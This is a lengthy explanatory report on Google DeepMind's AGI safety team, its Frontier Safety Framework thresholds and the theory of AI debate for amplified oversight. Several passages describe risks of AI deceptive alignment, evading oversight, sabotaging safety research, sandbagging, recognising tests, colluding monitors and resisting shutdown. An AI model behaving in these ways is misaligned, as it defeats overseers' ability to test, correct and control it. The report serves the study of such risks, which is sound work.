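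OpenAI could end its program by closing one team. Google would find that harder because so many teams now do part of its safety work. But this also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which team is responsible for a given safeguard, or to notice if one of those teams quietly stops doing its part.

### How the team chooses its work

Most ASAT researchers pick their own projects, but they have to find enough colleagues to keep a project going and convince Shah that it could plausibly make AI safer. Managers assign more of the work in Frontier Safety. Shah guessed that his own views drove roughly half of the team's priorities, through his authority, his arguments and other people's deference to him, though he called the number completely made up.

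Shah prefers what he calls "roofshots" to "moonshots". A roofshot is a fairly simple piece of work that improves safety a good deal, if someone sees the need for it in time and does it well. He expects a steady series of roofshots to achieve more than a moonshot, and sooner. He counts the team's research on debate as one such series.

OpenAI's four-year plan was a moonshot. Shah supports his view by arguing that impressive progress in most fields seems to come from many smaller steps. He may well be right, but alignment could be an exception. If controlling a superintelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, a long series of sensible projects might never produce it.

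Shah also wants the team to concentrate on work that Google is likely to use eventually, or that needs resources few outsiders have, such as large amounts of compute and direct access to the best models. He used to think the team should do whatever seemed most important. When someone wants to work on something outside these areas, he now tends to suggest a collaboration with outside researchers or a mentoring project. About ten team members did substantial mentoring, and over the previous year they had supervised some 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of outside work that the team advised on in the two years to July 2026.

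### Staff and computing power

Shah and colleagues reported in a 2024 post that the team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in 2024 up to the time of writing, so it nearly doubled overall. (Shah and Farquhar date the post to August 2024, although the copy in the team's newsletter is headed October.)

The post gives no headcount alongside its growth percentages, and the 2025 notice and 2026 update give neither a headcount nor a newer growth figure. Shah made some rough comparisons in 2025. He thought Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than Google DeepMind's, and that OpenAI's had been about the same size until people began to leave. He was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder of AI safety research, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this one team, and he had only skimmed a list of Open Philanthropy's grants.

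Google DeepMind has not publicly pledged a headcount or a share of its compute to the program. In early 2025, Shah wrote that a lack of compute was not holding back any of the team's projects and that he did not expect it to in the foreseeable future. The team had a much greater need for people, and he expected a staff increase of up to 25 per cent to do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in compute.

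OpenAI's team had a public pledge of compute and reportedly still ran short. This is partly because Leike's plan relied on compute for most of the research, while ASAT's plans depended more on hiring people and so needed less compute.

Shah was also trying to recruit people when he wrote this, and Google's position has become more difficult since. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google’s DeepMind*, reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines. One DeepMind engineer told her that when something goes badly at Google, the usual response is a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". ASAT has no compute pledge, so it would have no published figure to cite if such a reallocation reduced its share. OpenAI's example suggests that a pledge might not help much either if nobody outside the company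 can check whether it is being kept.

### What the two councils do

The AGI Safety Council recommends safety measures, studies best practices and works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), an internal review group. In 2025 the RSC's chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility. The RSC evaluates AGI research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published rules for its use of AI. According to Dragan and colleagues, the RSC also advises research and product teams and works in partnership with them.

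They do not state when the AGI Safety Council was set up, who belongs to it apart from Legg, or whether either council can stop a release. They also do not mention published minutes. The words "recommendations" and "advising" suggest that someone else makes the final decision. A recommendation from Legg may still be hard to ignore because he is a co-founder, but that influence would come from his standing in the company, not from the council's rules.

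The RSC also depends on principles that Google can rewrite. In February 2025, Nolan writes, the company removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had adopted the commitment in 2018 after protests over a military contract. After the removal, reviewers could no longer use the commitment to object to a project.

Legg's position is a possible weak point. He leads the AGI Safety Council, and in the 2024 and 2025 descriptions he is also ASAT's executive sponsor. Most of Kahn's sources thought OpenAI's team fared worse after Sutskever lost his influence. If Legg left Google, ASAT and the council would both lose their most senior supporter. ASAT would be less exposed than OpenAI's team was, because Dragan's organisation also looks after the safety of current Gemini models, which Google needs regardless of its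 views on AGI.

### Who runs the laboratory in late 2026

Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory in place of Hassabis, according to Google's pages. Pichai and Hassabis told staff on 5 August 2026, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Kavukcuoglu, then chief technology officer, would lead it as senior vice president and report to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis is now chair and chief scientist, and he continues to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

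Google's *Featured authors* page gave both men the same titles at the end of August. Cybernews' report on an October conference, *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*, also calls Hassabis chairman and chief scientist.

The change may have been smaller in practice than the titles suggest. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while". One of Nolan's engineers said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

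Pichai and Hassabis did not mention ASAT, Dragan's organisation or either council, so nothing in their messages suggests that the safety teams have new managers. Shah and Farquhar did not list ASAT's leaders or sponsor in their update the month before, so the team's latest list is from early 2025.

The laboratory's leadership did change. If a dispute between safety researchers and product managers reaches the top, it now goes to Kavukcuoglu, whose job is to develop Gemini, and above him to Pichai, who told staff in August that they had to "move fast". Hassabis was also responsible for Gemini, so he faced the same conflict. But as a founder with a Nobel Prize who had spent years trying to protect DeepMind from Google's commercial interests, he was probably better placed to refuse Pichai than Kavukcuoglu is.

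Three engineers told Nolan anonymously that losing Hassabis without getting a new chief executive meant losing some of the laboratory's independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Nolan does not identify the engineers as safety researchers, so their remarks are better evidence of the general mood than of any change in ASAT's position.

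The clearest change concerns the staff who work on AI responsibility. MSPoweruser's *Google announces merging DeepMind and Research teams* describes how Google moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in 2024. The plan that DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 would reverse direction by moving responsibility staff out of the laboratory, though they may not be the same people. The senior director of responsibility co-chaired the RSC in 2025, so the plan could affect that council more than it affects ASAT.

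Google DeepMind has also lost safety staff over how Google uses its models. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner resigned in June after more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, and gave the deal as the trigger. He had argued against it internally for months and had tried to win Dean's support. Leike left OpenAI because he thought it was neglecting his team's work, while Turner's stated complaint was about a contract, which better funding would not have helped an alignment team prevent.

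Legg and Hassabis have meanwhile taken on a more public role at the DeepMind Institute. In *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, Constantin (2026) names them as its directors, along with Google senior vice president James Manyika, and says Legg is also its managing editor. Their opening essay lists the loss of control over self-improving AI systems among the dangers to prepare for. Other essays cover economic policy and the testing of advanced models. The institute says its essays should not be taken as Google's official view, and its founders describe it as a place to publish and discuss ideas, with no part in approving models.

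At the Dublin conference in October, Hassabis urged companies and governments to build secure environments for testing autonomous AI agents before releasing them, and to learn about containment from experts in nuclear and biological safety. As chair, he can advise Kavukcuoglu to do the same, but he no longer makes the decision.

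## How does the 2025 approach plan without a date?

Leike worked backwards from mid-2027 to decide what his team should have finished by 2025 and 2026. Shah and colleagues had no such date, and in the 2025 plan they used five assumptions about how AI will develop to decide which safety measures to prepare and which risks to leave for later. Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), a change in what a model can do then triggers the work.

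### Five assumptions about how AI will develop

Shah and colleagues assume that companies will go on building AI much as they do now, by applying more computing power, more data and better algorithms to systems that learn and search. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions, called this assumption fairly loose in Filan's AXRP interview *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025). It would still hold if another design replaced the transformer, which today's language models use, but not if developers switched to copying human brains into computers. If progress stalls, much of the planned safety work will no longer be relevant, but much of the danger will also be gone. If a different kind of AI replaces the current one, Shah and colleagues would have to rethink the plan from the start.

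Google DeepMind also sees no reason for AI to stop improving when it reaches the level of the best humans. In chess, AI went far past that level. The top program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, a gap at which the program should win almost every game. The case for AI in general is weaker. Google DeepMind looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level and did not find one. Its plan therefore cannot rely on human judgment alone and needs amplified oversight.

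The third assumption is that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts. Shah and colleagues conclude that a wide range of dates is plausible, including some before the end of this decade, so some measures have to be available soon.

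Progress might also speed up sharply. If AI systems take over the research that improves AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a simple growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of computing power c. Then:

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves, and θ is a constant. The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r equals 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so growth is faster than exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

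Researchers have not settled which case applies to AI. In computer chess, where the data are best, they estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other areas of software, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the large experiments that AI research needs, which would slow growth, and any increase in computing power, which would speed it up. Shah and colleagues claim only that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for. Such growth would leave people very little time to notice and fix a new problem, so AI would have to take on more of the safety work as well.

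The plan relies most on its last assumption, approximate continuity, which is that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly as companies put in more computing power, data and research effort. Capabilities do not have to improve smoothly from month to month. If AI systems did a year's worth of research in a week, capabilities might leap within that week, but the assumption would still hold if the leap was in step with the research done.

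### The anytime approach and its price

Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime" because they want Google DeepMind to be able to introduce safety measures quickly whenever it needs them. This favours measures that fit the way companies already train and run models. For example, a company can monitor a model's outputs without changing how it builds the model. A method that required a new kind of AI would not qualify, even if it were much safer.

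Shah and colleagues accept that other methods might offer stronger, more general guarantees. Their examples are formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems. They consider both worth funding as long-term bets but leave them out of the plan because nobody knows whether they would be ready in time. The methods they chose are more improvised and have, in their words, "rough edges".

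The downside of this choice depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives by 2030, a proof technique that needs twenty years of work would be no help. If it arrives in 2045, Google DeepMind might have spent two decades improving makeshift defences instead of helping to develop something more reliable. Albanie told Filan that the uncertainty justifies some variety in the research, although some of those projects would make little sense if progress became very fast. OpenAI's four-year goal also left little room for slow theoretical work, so Google DeepMind faces this trade-off even without a deadline.

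The plan sorts dangers into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A misaligned AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's wishes, while an AI that makes a mistake does not foresee the harm. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Their first line of defence against misalignment is to train the model to pursue the goals people intend, with amplified oversight to help judge its behaviour. The second is security measures around the model that limit the harm it can do if training fails.

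### Why continuity matters so much

Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, so they prepare only for those that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. A company that anticipates a capability can build defences before its models have it and test the plan on each new model. Researchers can leave more distant risks until they know which capabilities would cause them.

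There is reasonably good evidence that broad measures of ability grow smoothly. Researchers who extrapolated overall scores on two large benchmarks to models trained with ten times as much computing power were off by at most about 20 percentage points. That error is still large for predicting whether a model will cross a particular threshold. Results on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance level to above 90 per cent in one step. In one of these, GPT-4's result on the Hindsight Neglect test, the computing power used for training had risen roughly tenfold.

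The plan can still work if a model occasionally shows a surprising gain in one narrow skill, since a dangerous task usually requires several skills. It would work much less well if surprises were frequent or if all skills suddenly improved at once. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case, a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. They think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem in that case. Tests on the old model would be a poor guide to the new one. Wider safety margins would help with smaller jumps, but if progress were unpredictable enough, no company could afford adequate protection.

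A jump could also come from outside the company. If users find a new way to prompt a model or equip it with tools, they may suddenly gain access to abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

Postponing work on a risk also requires continuing to check whether the reasons for waiting still hold. One risk that Shah and colleagues put off is goal drift, in which a model learns so much while working that its goals change and its safety training becomes unreliable. They thought this was some way off, partly because AI was still poor at learning new skills as it worked. They cited ARC-AGI, a test of this skill designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. They wanted researchers to keep tracking how well models learn in this way, so that they would notice if goal drift became more plausible. A high score on such a test would weaken one of the reasons for waiting, though it would not show that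 a model's goals drift.

Filan asked Albanie how useful continuity would be if progress were smooth but extremely fast. He imagined a company that needed new safety measures every three days, and then every day and a half, which would be too fast even for Google DeepMind's staff. Albanie agreed that AI systems would then have to do much of the safety research, and said progress would have to stop if the company could not be confident enough in that arrangement. Relying on AI for safety research would make Google DeepMind's plan look a lot like OpenAI's.

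Having each model help align its successor would also depend heavily on the first line of defence, which is aligning the model itself. Shah and colleagues point out that an aligned model would do its best at this work, while security measures might only keep a misaligned one from causing a disaster. Those measures could not make it do good research, and people might not notice if it sabotaged the work.

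### Capability thresholds in place of dates

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (FSF) gives Google DeepMind a way to decide when to act. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels (CCLs). To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the minimum capabilities it would need to do so, according to version 3.1 of the framework (2026).

Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations to test how close a model is to each Critical Capability Level (CCL). Outsiders may work hard to get dangerous help from a model, so testers try to bring out its full ability by giving it tools and extra computing power. The company normally does a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model externally. It also assesses a later version if the model has improved enough to cast doubt on the earlier judgment that its risks were acceptable.

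Waiting until a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) could leave too little time to build a safeguard, so staff also set a lower alert threshold. It is meant to warn them that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The gap between the threshold and the CCL is a safety buffer.

Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and staff test for the relevant capability every three months. If a model passed the alert threshold the day after a test, staff would not find out for about three months. They would then need six more to finish the safeguard, so the alert threshold has to be at least nine months of progress below the CCL. If progress doubles in speed, the same buffer lasts only four and a half months. More frequent tests would not solve the problem, because even an immediate warning would leave less than the six months needed to build the safeguard. The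 company would have to set the alert threshold lower or start work before the alert.

Google DeepMind's program has no completion date, but it still depends on forecasts for each dangerous capability. Staff can test models more often and change the alert threshold, but to decide how far below the critical capability level (CCL) to set that threshold, they need to estimate how soon a model will reach the CCL.

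### An example: the cyber threshold

A model reaches the cyber critical capability level (CCL) when it gives people enough extra help with high-impact attacks to severely increase the expected harm. If a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the CCL, consulting internal and outside experts as needed, and draw up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards such as monitoring, identity checks, and fixes for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, staff may simply move the alert threshold.

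When a model reaches the CCL, Google DeepMind recommends stronger security to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough, before an external release. A group within the company then has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google was worried about the cyber capabilities of its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, so when it introduced the model on 30 September 2026, it at first gave access only to trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. It planned to widen access in stages while it improved the safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in the summary of its frontier safety assessment, could not rule out that the model had crossed various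 thresholds. If testers cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it makes sense to restrict access first, because waiting for proof could use up the time needed to build safeguards.

### How the thresholds have changed

The first version of the FSF dates from 17 May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. On the same day, Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* covers the next version, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A member of the AI governance group GovAI reviewed version 3.1 in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

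| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | CCLs for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, with security and deployment measures |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Ways to detect and monitor deceptive alignment, where a model hides aims its developers did not intend; a procedure for deployment measures against misuse |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A CCL for harmful manipulation; more protocols for models that could greatly speed up AI research; safety case reviews for large internal deployments of such models |
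| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Tracked capability levels; stronger recommended security for misuse CCLs; misalignment and machine learning research combined into one area |

The change in version 3.0 to cover internal use was important because a company might use a model to automate its own research long before selling the model. Flynn and colleagues were concerned that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct it, change it or shut it down.

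Tracked capability levels, or TCLs, are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, staff cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) used both TCLs and the higher thresholds.

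### Can anyone check that a safeguard is ready?

People can check a promise with a deadline once the date passes. A promise to be ready when needed is harder to check, because its real test comes only when a dangerous model exists, and a failure then could be disastrous.

Shah and colleagues propose testing the safeguards beforehand. A red team, a group playing the attacker, tries to get past them and cause a harmless stand-in for the real damage. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a weakened version of them, to make up for the greater effort real attackers might put in. To test safeguards against misalignment, the team can prompt or retrain the model to attempt harm and see how far it gets. Staff then use the results as evidence in a safety case.

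Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case for misalignment:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried.
- **Supervision:** people or monitoring systems would notice a harmful action and stop it in time.
- **Incentives:** the training process gave the model the intended goal.
- **Understanding:** researchers know enough about the finished model's workings to certify that its outputs are safe.

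In 2025, Google DeepMind thought it could still argue that existing models were safe because they lacked the ability to cause severe harm, but that this argument might soon stop applying. Arguing for safety from an understanding of how a model works was far out of reach, and nobody knew how to show that training had covered enough of the situations a model might meet. Supervision looks like the most practical replacement, but it can fail if the AI doing the monitoring is also misaligned and chooses not to report what it sees.

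This is a good answer for a safeguard that already exists and a model that staff can test. It is less convincing for future models, partly because the FSF lets Google DeepMind wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific mitigations. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate what stronger models will require. That is understandable, but waiting weakens the anytime approach, because a company cannot put a measure in place quickly if it has not yet decided what the measure is.

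The first CCL for machine learning research is also hard to spot in advance. A model reaches it when the company has used the model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The acceleration has already happened by then, so any warning has to come from the alert threshold. Google DeepMind can at least measure how much AI is helping its own researchers, and it expects few outsiders to put more effort than it does into using AI to speed up AI development.

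The tests may also be misleading. Zvi reports that Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise when someone is testing it. A model that behaves differently during tests could make a safeguard seem ready when it is not. Google considers both this problem and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This helps, but a safety case that relies on test results now also needs evidence that the model did not adjust its behaviour for the test.

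The FSF also does not clearly include the stop that Albanie described. If a model reaches a CCL for machine learning research, Google DeepMind requires adequate deployment safeguards before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It does not require them for further development, as long as security is adequate. Staff could therefore reject a safety case while the company went on training a more capable model. The GovAI team member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds that the policy does not make clear who can block a deployment.

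### How the 2030 assumption looks in 2026

Shah and colleagues consider powerful AI plausible by 2030, but they are not setting a target or predicting that it will arrive then. Albanie told Filan that the team would very probably revise the plan before that date. The team chose a five-year horizon partly because they could still make informed estimates of the available computing power and data that far ahead.

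Legg, a co-author of the paper, stood by his forecast of an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028. By this he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. The plan's Exceptional AGI probably falls between minimal and full AGI. Legg's forecast is therefore compatible with the 2030 assumption, but does not make 2030 the most likely date for the systems the plan covers.

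Hassabis changed his forecast much more during the year. He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January 2026 he thought it was five to ten years away, but a few months later he spoke of "2030 plus or minus a year", as the AI critic Marcus points out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By October he expected AGI in two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

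Marcus preferred the January forecast and did not expect AGI this decade. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so his public estimates may not be purely technical judgments.

If Hassabis is now right, AGI by his strict definition could arrive before 2030. A change like that would force a team with a four-year schedule to redo it. Shah and colleagues already treated such an early date as plausible, so their written plan can stay the same. But safety teams would have much less time to build and test safeguards, and nothing in the plan automatically gives them more staff or computing power when the forecast dates move closer.

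## How does amplified oversight work, and how far has it got?

Google DeepMind's first line of defence against misalignment depends on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge what they could not judge alone. In 2024 Shah and colleagues listed it as one of ASAT's three big bets, along with frontier safety and interpretability. Researchers have worked on debate, its main method, since 2018, so it is a fair example of how a program without a deadline handles a hard problem.

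### What the team is aiming for

ASAT wants the supervision of any single output to be as close as possible to what a person could provide if they completely understood why the AI produced it. In the 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues add that this imaginary person could also reflect on the right decision for as long as they liked. Nobody can do this for a superhuman AI, so real methods can only approach this ideal. The definition covers one output at a time, and the team chose the term "amplified oversight" because the more common name, "scalable oversight", can suggest watching over a huge number of outputs, which is a different problem.

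If an AI wrote a legal contract several thousand pages long, even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it did what their client wanted. But a second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, might point to a few lines that a lawyer could read in minutes and judge for themselves.

This is the same idea as Leike's critic models at OpenAI, and it has the weakness Filan raised with him, that the critique itself may be wrong or misleading. A lawyer who cannot judge the contract may not be able to judge a clever objection to it either. In a debate, another AI answers the objection, the critic replies, and they continue until they reach a point simple enough for the person to decide.

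The 2025 plan concentrates on debate for two reasons. Debate has a mathematical theory, so researchers can study parts of it before superhuman AI exists, and language models are now good enough to test it with. Shah and colleagues also compare debate with weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of the OpenAI team's best-known experiment. They are more hopeful about improving the judge's feedback than about controlling what a model learns from flawed feedback.

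### How a debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a debate about software might go:

1. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it.
2. The reviewer claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
3. The author of the code works through the function step by step and argues that the result is correct.
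4. The reviewer picks out one of those steps, where the code calls a standard library, and claims that the library does not behave as the author says.
5. The author cites the library's documentation.
6. The reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library.

A human judge can now look up which version the system runs. The judge only has to understand this narrow question, not the whole change, and whoever is right gets the reward. Over many such debates, training should teach the author to write code that holds up to this kind of criticism.

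For this to work, lying without getting caught must be harder for an AI than refuting a lie. The central question in the research is whether that is true.

The case for optimism comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In a board game that lasts 40 moves, with 30 options at each move, there are about 10^59 ways the game could go, so nobody can check them all to find out whether White can force a win. But if two perfect players disagree about the answer, they can play the game out. If White can force a win, the player who said so will take White and win whatever the opponent does. The judge only has to know the rules and look at the final position to see who was right.

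Irving and his co-authors proved a general version of this in 2018. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. By watching two perfect debaters, this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The question about the board game is one of these problems. The judge sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but perfect debaters take the whole tree into account when they choose that path.

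Dishonest debaters can still use tricks, such as asserting something on one path of the argument and denying it on another, since the judge will see only one path. Under a later rule called cross-examination, a debater can wipe the opponent's memory of the current debate, ask whether a statement is true, and use the answer against them if it contradicts an earlier claim. With this rule, debate can in theory settle an even larger class of problems, called NEXP.

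All of this assumes perfect debaters. Shah and colleagues point out that an ideal AI's ability to refute a lie doesn't help if the AI systems people actually train can't refute it.

### One false step among a hundred

The most serious known problem with debate is obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, defends a false claim by splitting it into 100 subclaims and saying that it is true because all 100 are true. Exactly one subclaim is false, but even Alice does not know which, and the judge has time to check only one subclaim.

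Bob, the honest debater, knows that Alice's claim is false, so he knows that one of her 100 subclaims is wrong. He cannot tell which one either, so he has to pick one at random for the judge to check, with a 1 in 100 chance of picking the false one. In the other 99 cases, the judge finds nothing wrong, Alice wins, and training rewards her for lying. If each subclaim is itself too hard to check and Alice splits it into another 100, Bob's chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

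Prime numbers give a real example. If someone multiplies two very large primes, a quick test will show that the result is not prime, but no known method can find the two factors in a reasonable time. Alice can claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into 100 ranges, and say that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test and know that she is lying, but neither can say which range contains a factor. Bob could ask the judge to run the test, if the rules allowed it, but many questions have no such test.

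Researchers came across the problem in experiments as well as in theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this suggests that training could lead debaters towards such arguments without anyone intending it. If it did, the debates would look thorough, but the judge's feedback would be nearly useless.

### Changing the rules of debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras had already proposed one way around this, called doubly-efficient debate. In the 2018 theory, an honest debater might need unlimited computing power to win. Under the newer rules, an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with unlimited power, and the judge still checks very little.

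The drawback is that the debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. In the software example, the author would need to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection. The original form of debate was attractive because it went into detail only where the debaters disagreed. In 2024 Shah and colleagues said the version that requires the full argument was "not quite yet what we want". They wanted the honest debater's work to depend on the length of an argument that an AI could follow, which may be far shorter, and said they were working on this.

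Prover-estimator debate followed in June 2025. Irving, who had left Google DeepMind by then, was again a co-author. Under the new rules, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

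In the example with 100 subclaims, Bob can now say that exactly one of them is false and that he has no idea which. He gives each one a 99 per cent chance of being true, and concludes that Alice's main claim is false. Alice has to find fault with one of these numbers. Suppose she picks a subclaim at random and says that 99 per cent is too low. If the subclaim is true, Bob was off by 0.01 and she gains 0.01. If it is the false one, she loses 0.99. On average she gets:

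0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

So Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw so well that she cannot find it herself.

A full debate has several rounds. In each round, the rules compare Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave for the same claim a round earlier, and Alice can gain reward from any inconsistency if she predicts its direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. If Bob is the dishonest one, he can give false probabilities for a while, but eventually he must contradict either himself or the human judge. Because the possible reward grows each round, Alice then wins back more than she has lost.

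### What prover-estimator debate assumes

Bob's new power creates a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 of her subclaims are true and she knows it. Bob can still say that exactly one is false and give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.01 on each subclaim, so Alice can gain almost nothing by proving him wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the subclaims. They measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

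probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Alice's argument needs all 100 subclaims to be true, so ρ is 100. A 1 per cent doubt about each one can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

Now take the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Bob would therefore need to give every supporting study a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. Here ρ is only 4. Alice can easily attack such large doubts about sound studies.

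The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, but does badly with long chains of reasoning where every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check and use the new kind of debate for the rest. But a lot of important work mixes the two kinds of reasoning. A security flaw in a large program may depend on one line, and it is unclear whether an honest programmer could always write enough tests to make the case for the code stable.

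If no stable argument exists for a true claim, the judge will reject it, which is a safer mistake than accepting a false one. The proof that Bob can stop a dishonest Alice does not need stability, but it holds on average over many questions and does not guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate.

The honest prover also has to know the answers to all the subclaims in her argument. This excludes conclusions that an AI reaches reliably without being able to justify every part.

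The new rules could make training much more efficient. Under the original rules, with three rounds of ten subclaims each, training might need about 1,000 debates before Bob caught one hidden flaw by guessing. With a stability of 4, the new rules need on the order of 64 debates to give a useful signal.

However, the upper limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and far beyond what any computer could handle for 100. Bob might need much less effort in practice, and he needs hardly any in the simple example above. But the general guarantee is only useful when Alice splits her claim into a few parts at a time.

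The proof also shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to make one. It constructs him through a series of corrections that each require the right answers, which the debate was supposed to find. Ordinary training would have to produce a similar Bob, and only experiments can show whether it does.

The July 2026 version of the paper reports that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability incorrectly. The last three authors, who work at American universities, found and corrected the mistake. This is a reason to publish such work and continue it. If Google DeepMind had started training models on the basis of the preprint, it would have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

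### What happened when language models debated

Google DeepMind published its largest test of debate, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues), in 2024. The test used weaker language models in place of human judges and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading model, as both debaters. It included 128 questions from each of nine sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and reading comprehension. Every question had two possible answers, and the debaters argued for opposite ones over three rounds before the judge chose.

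The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answered without help. In the other, called consultancy, a single AI argued for an answer and the judge could question it. The researchers had the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time.

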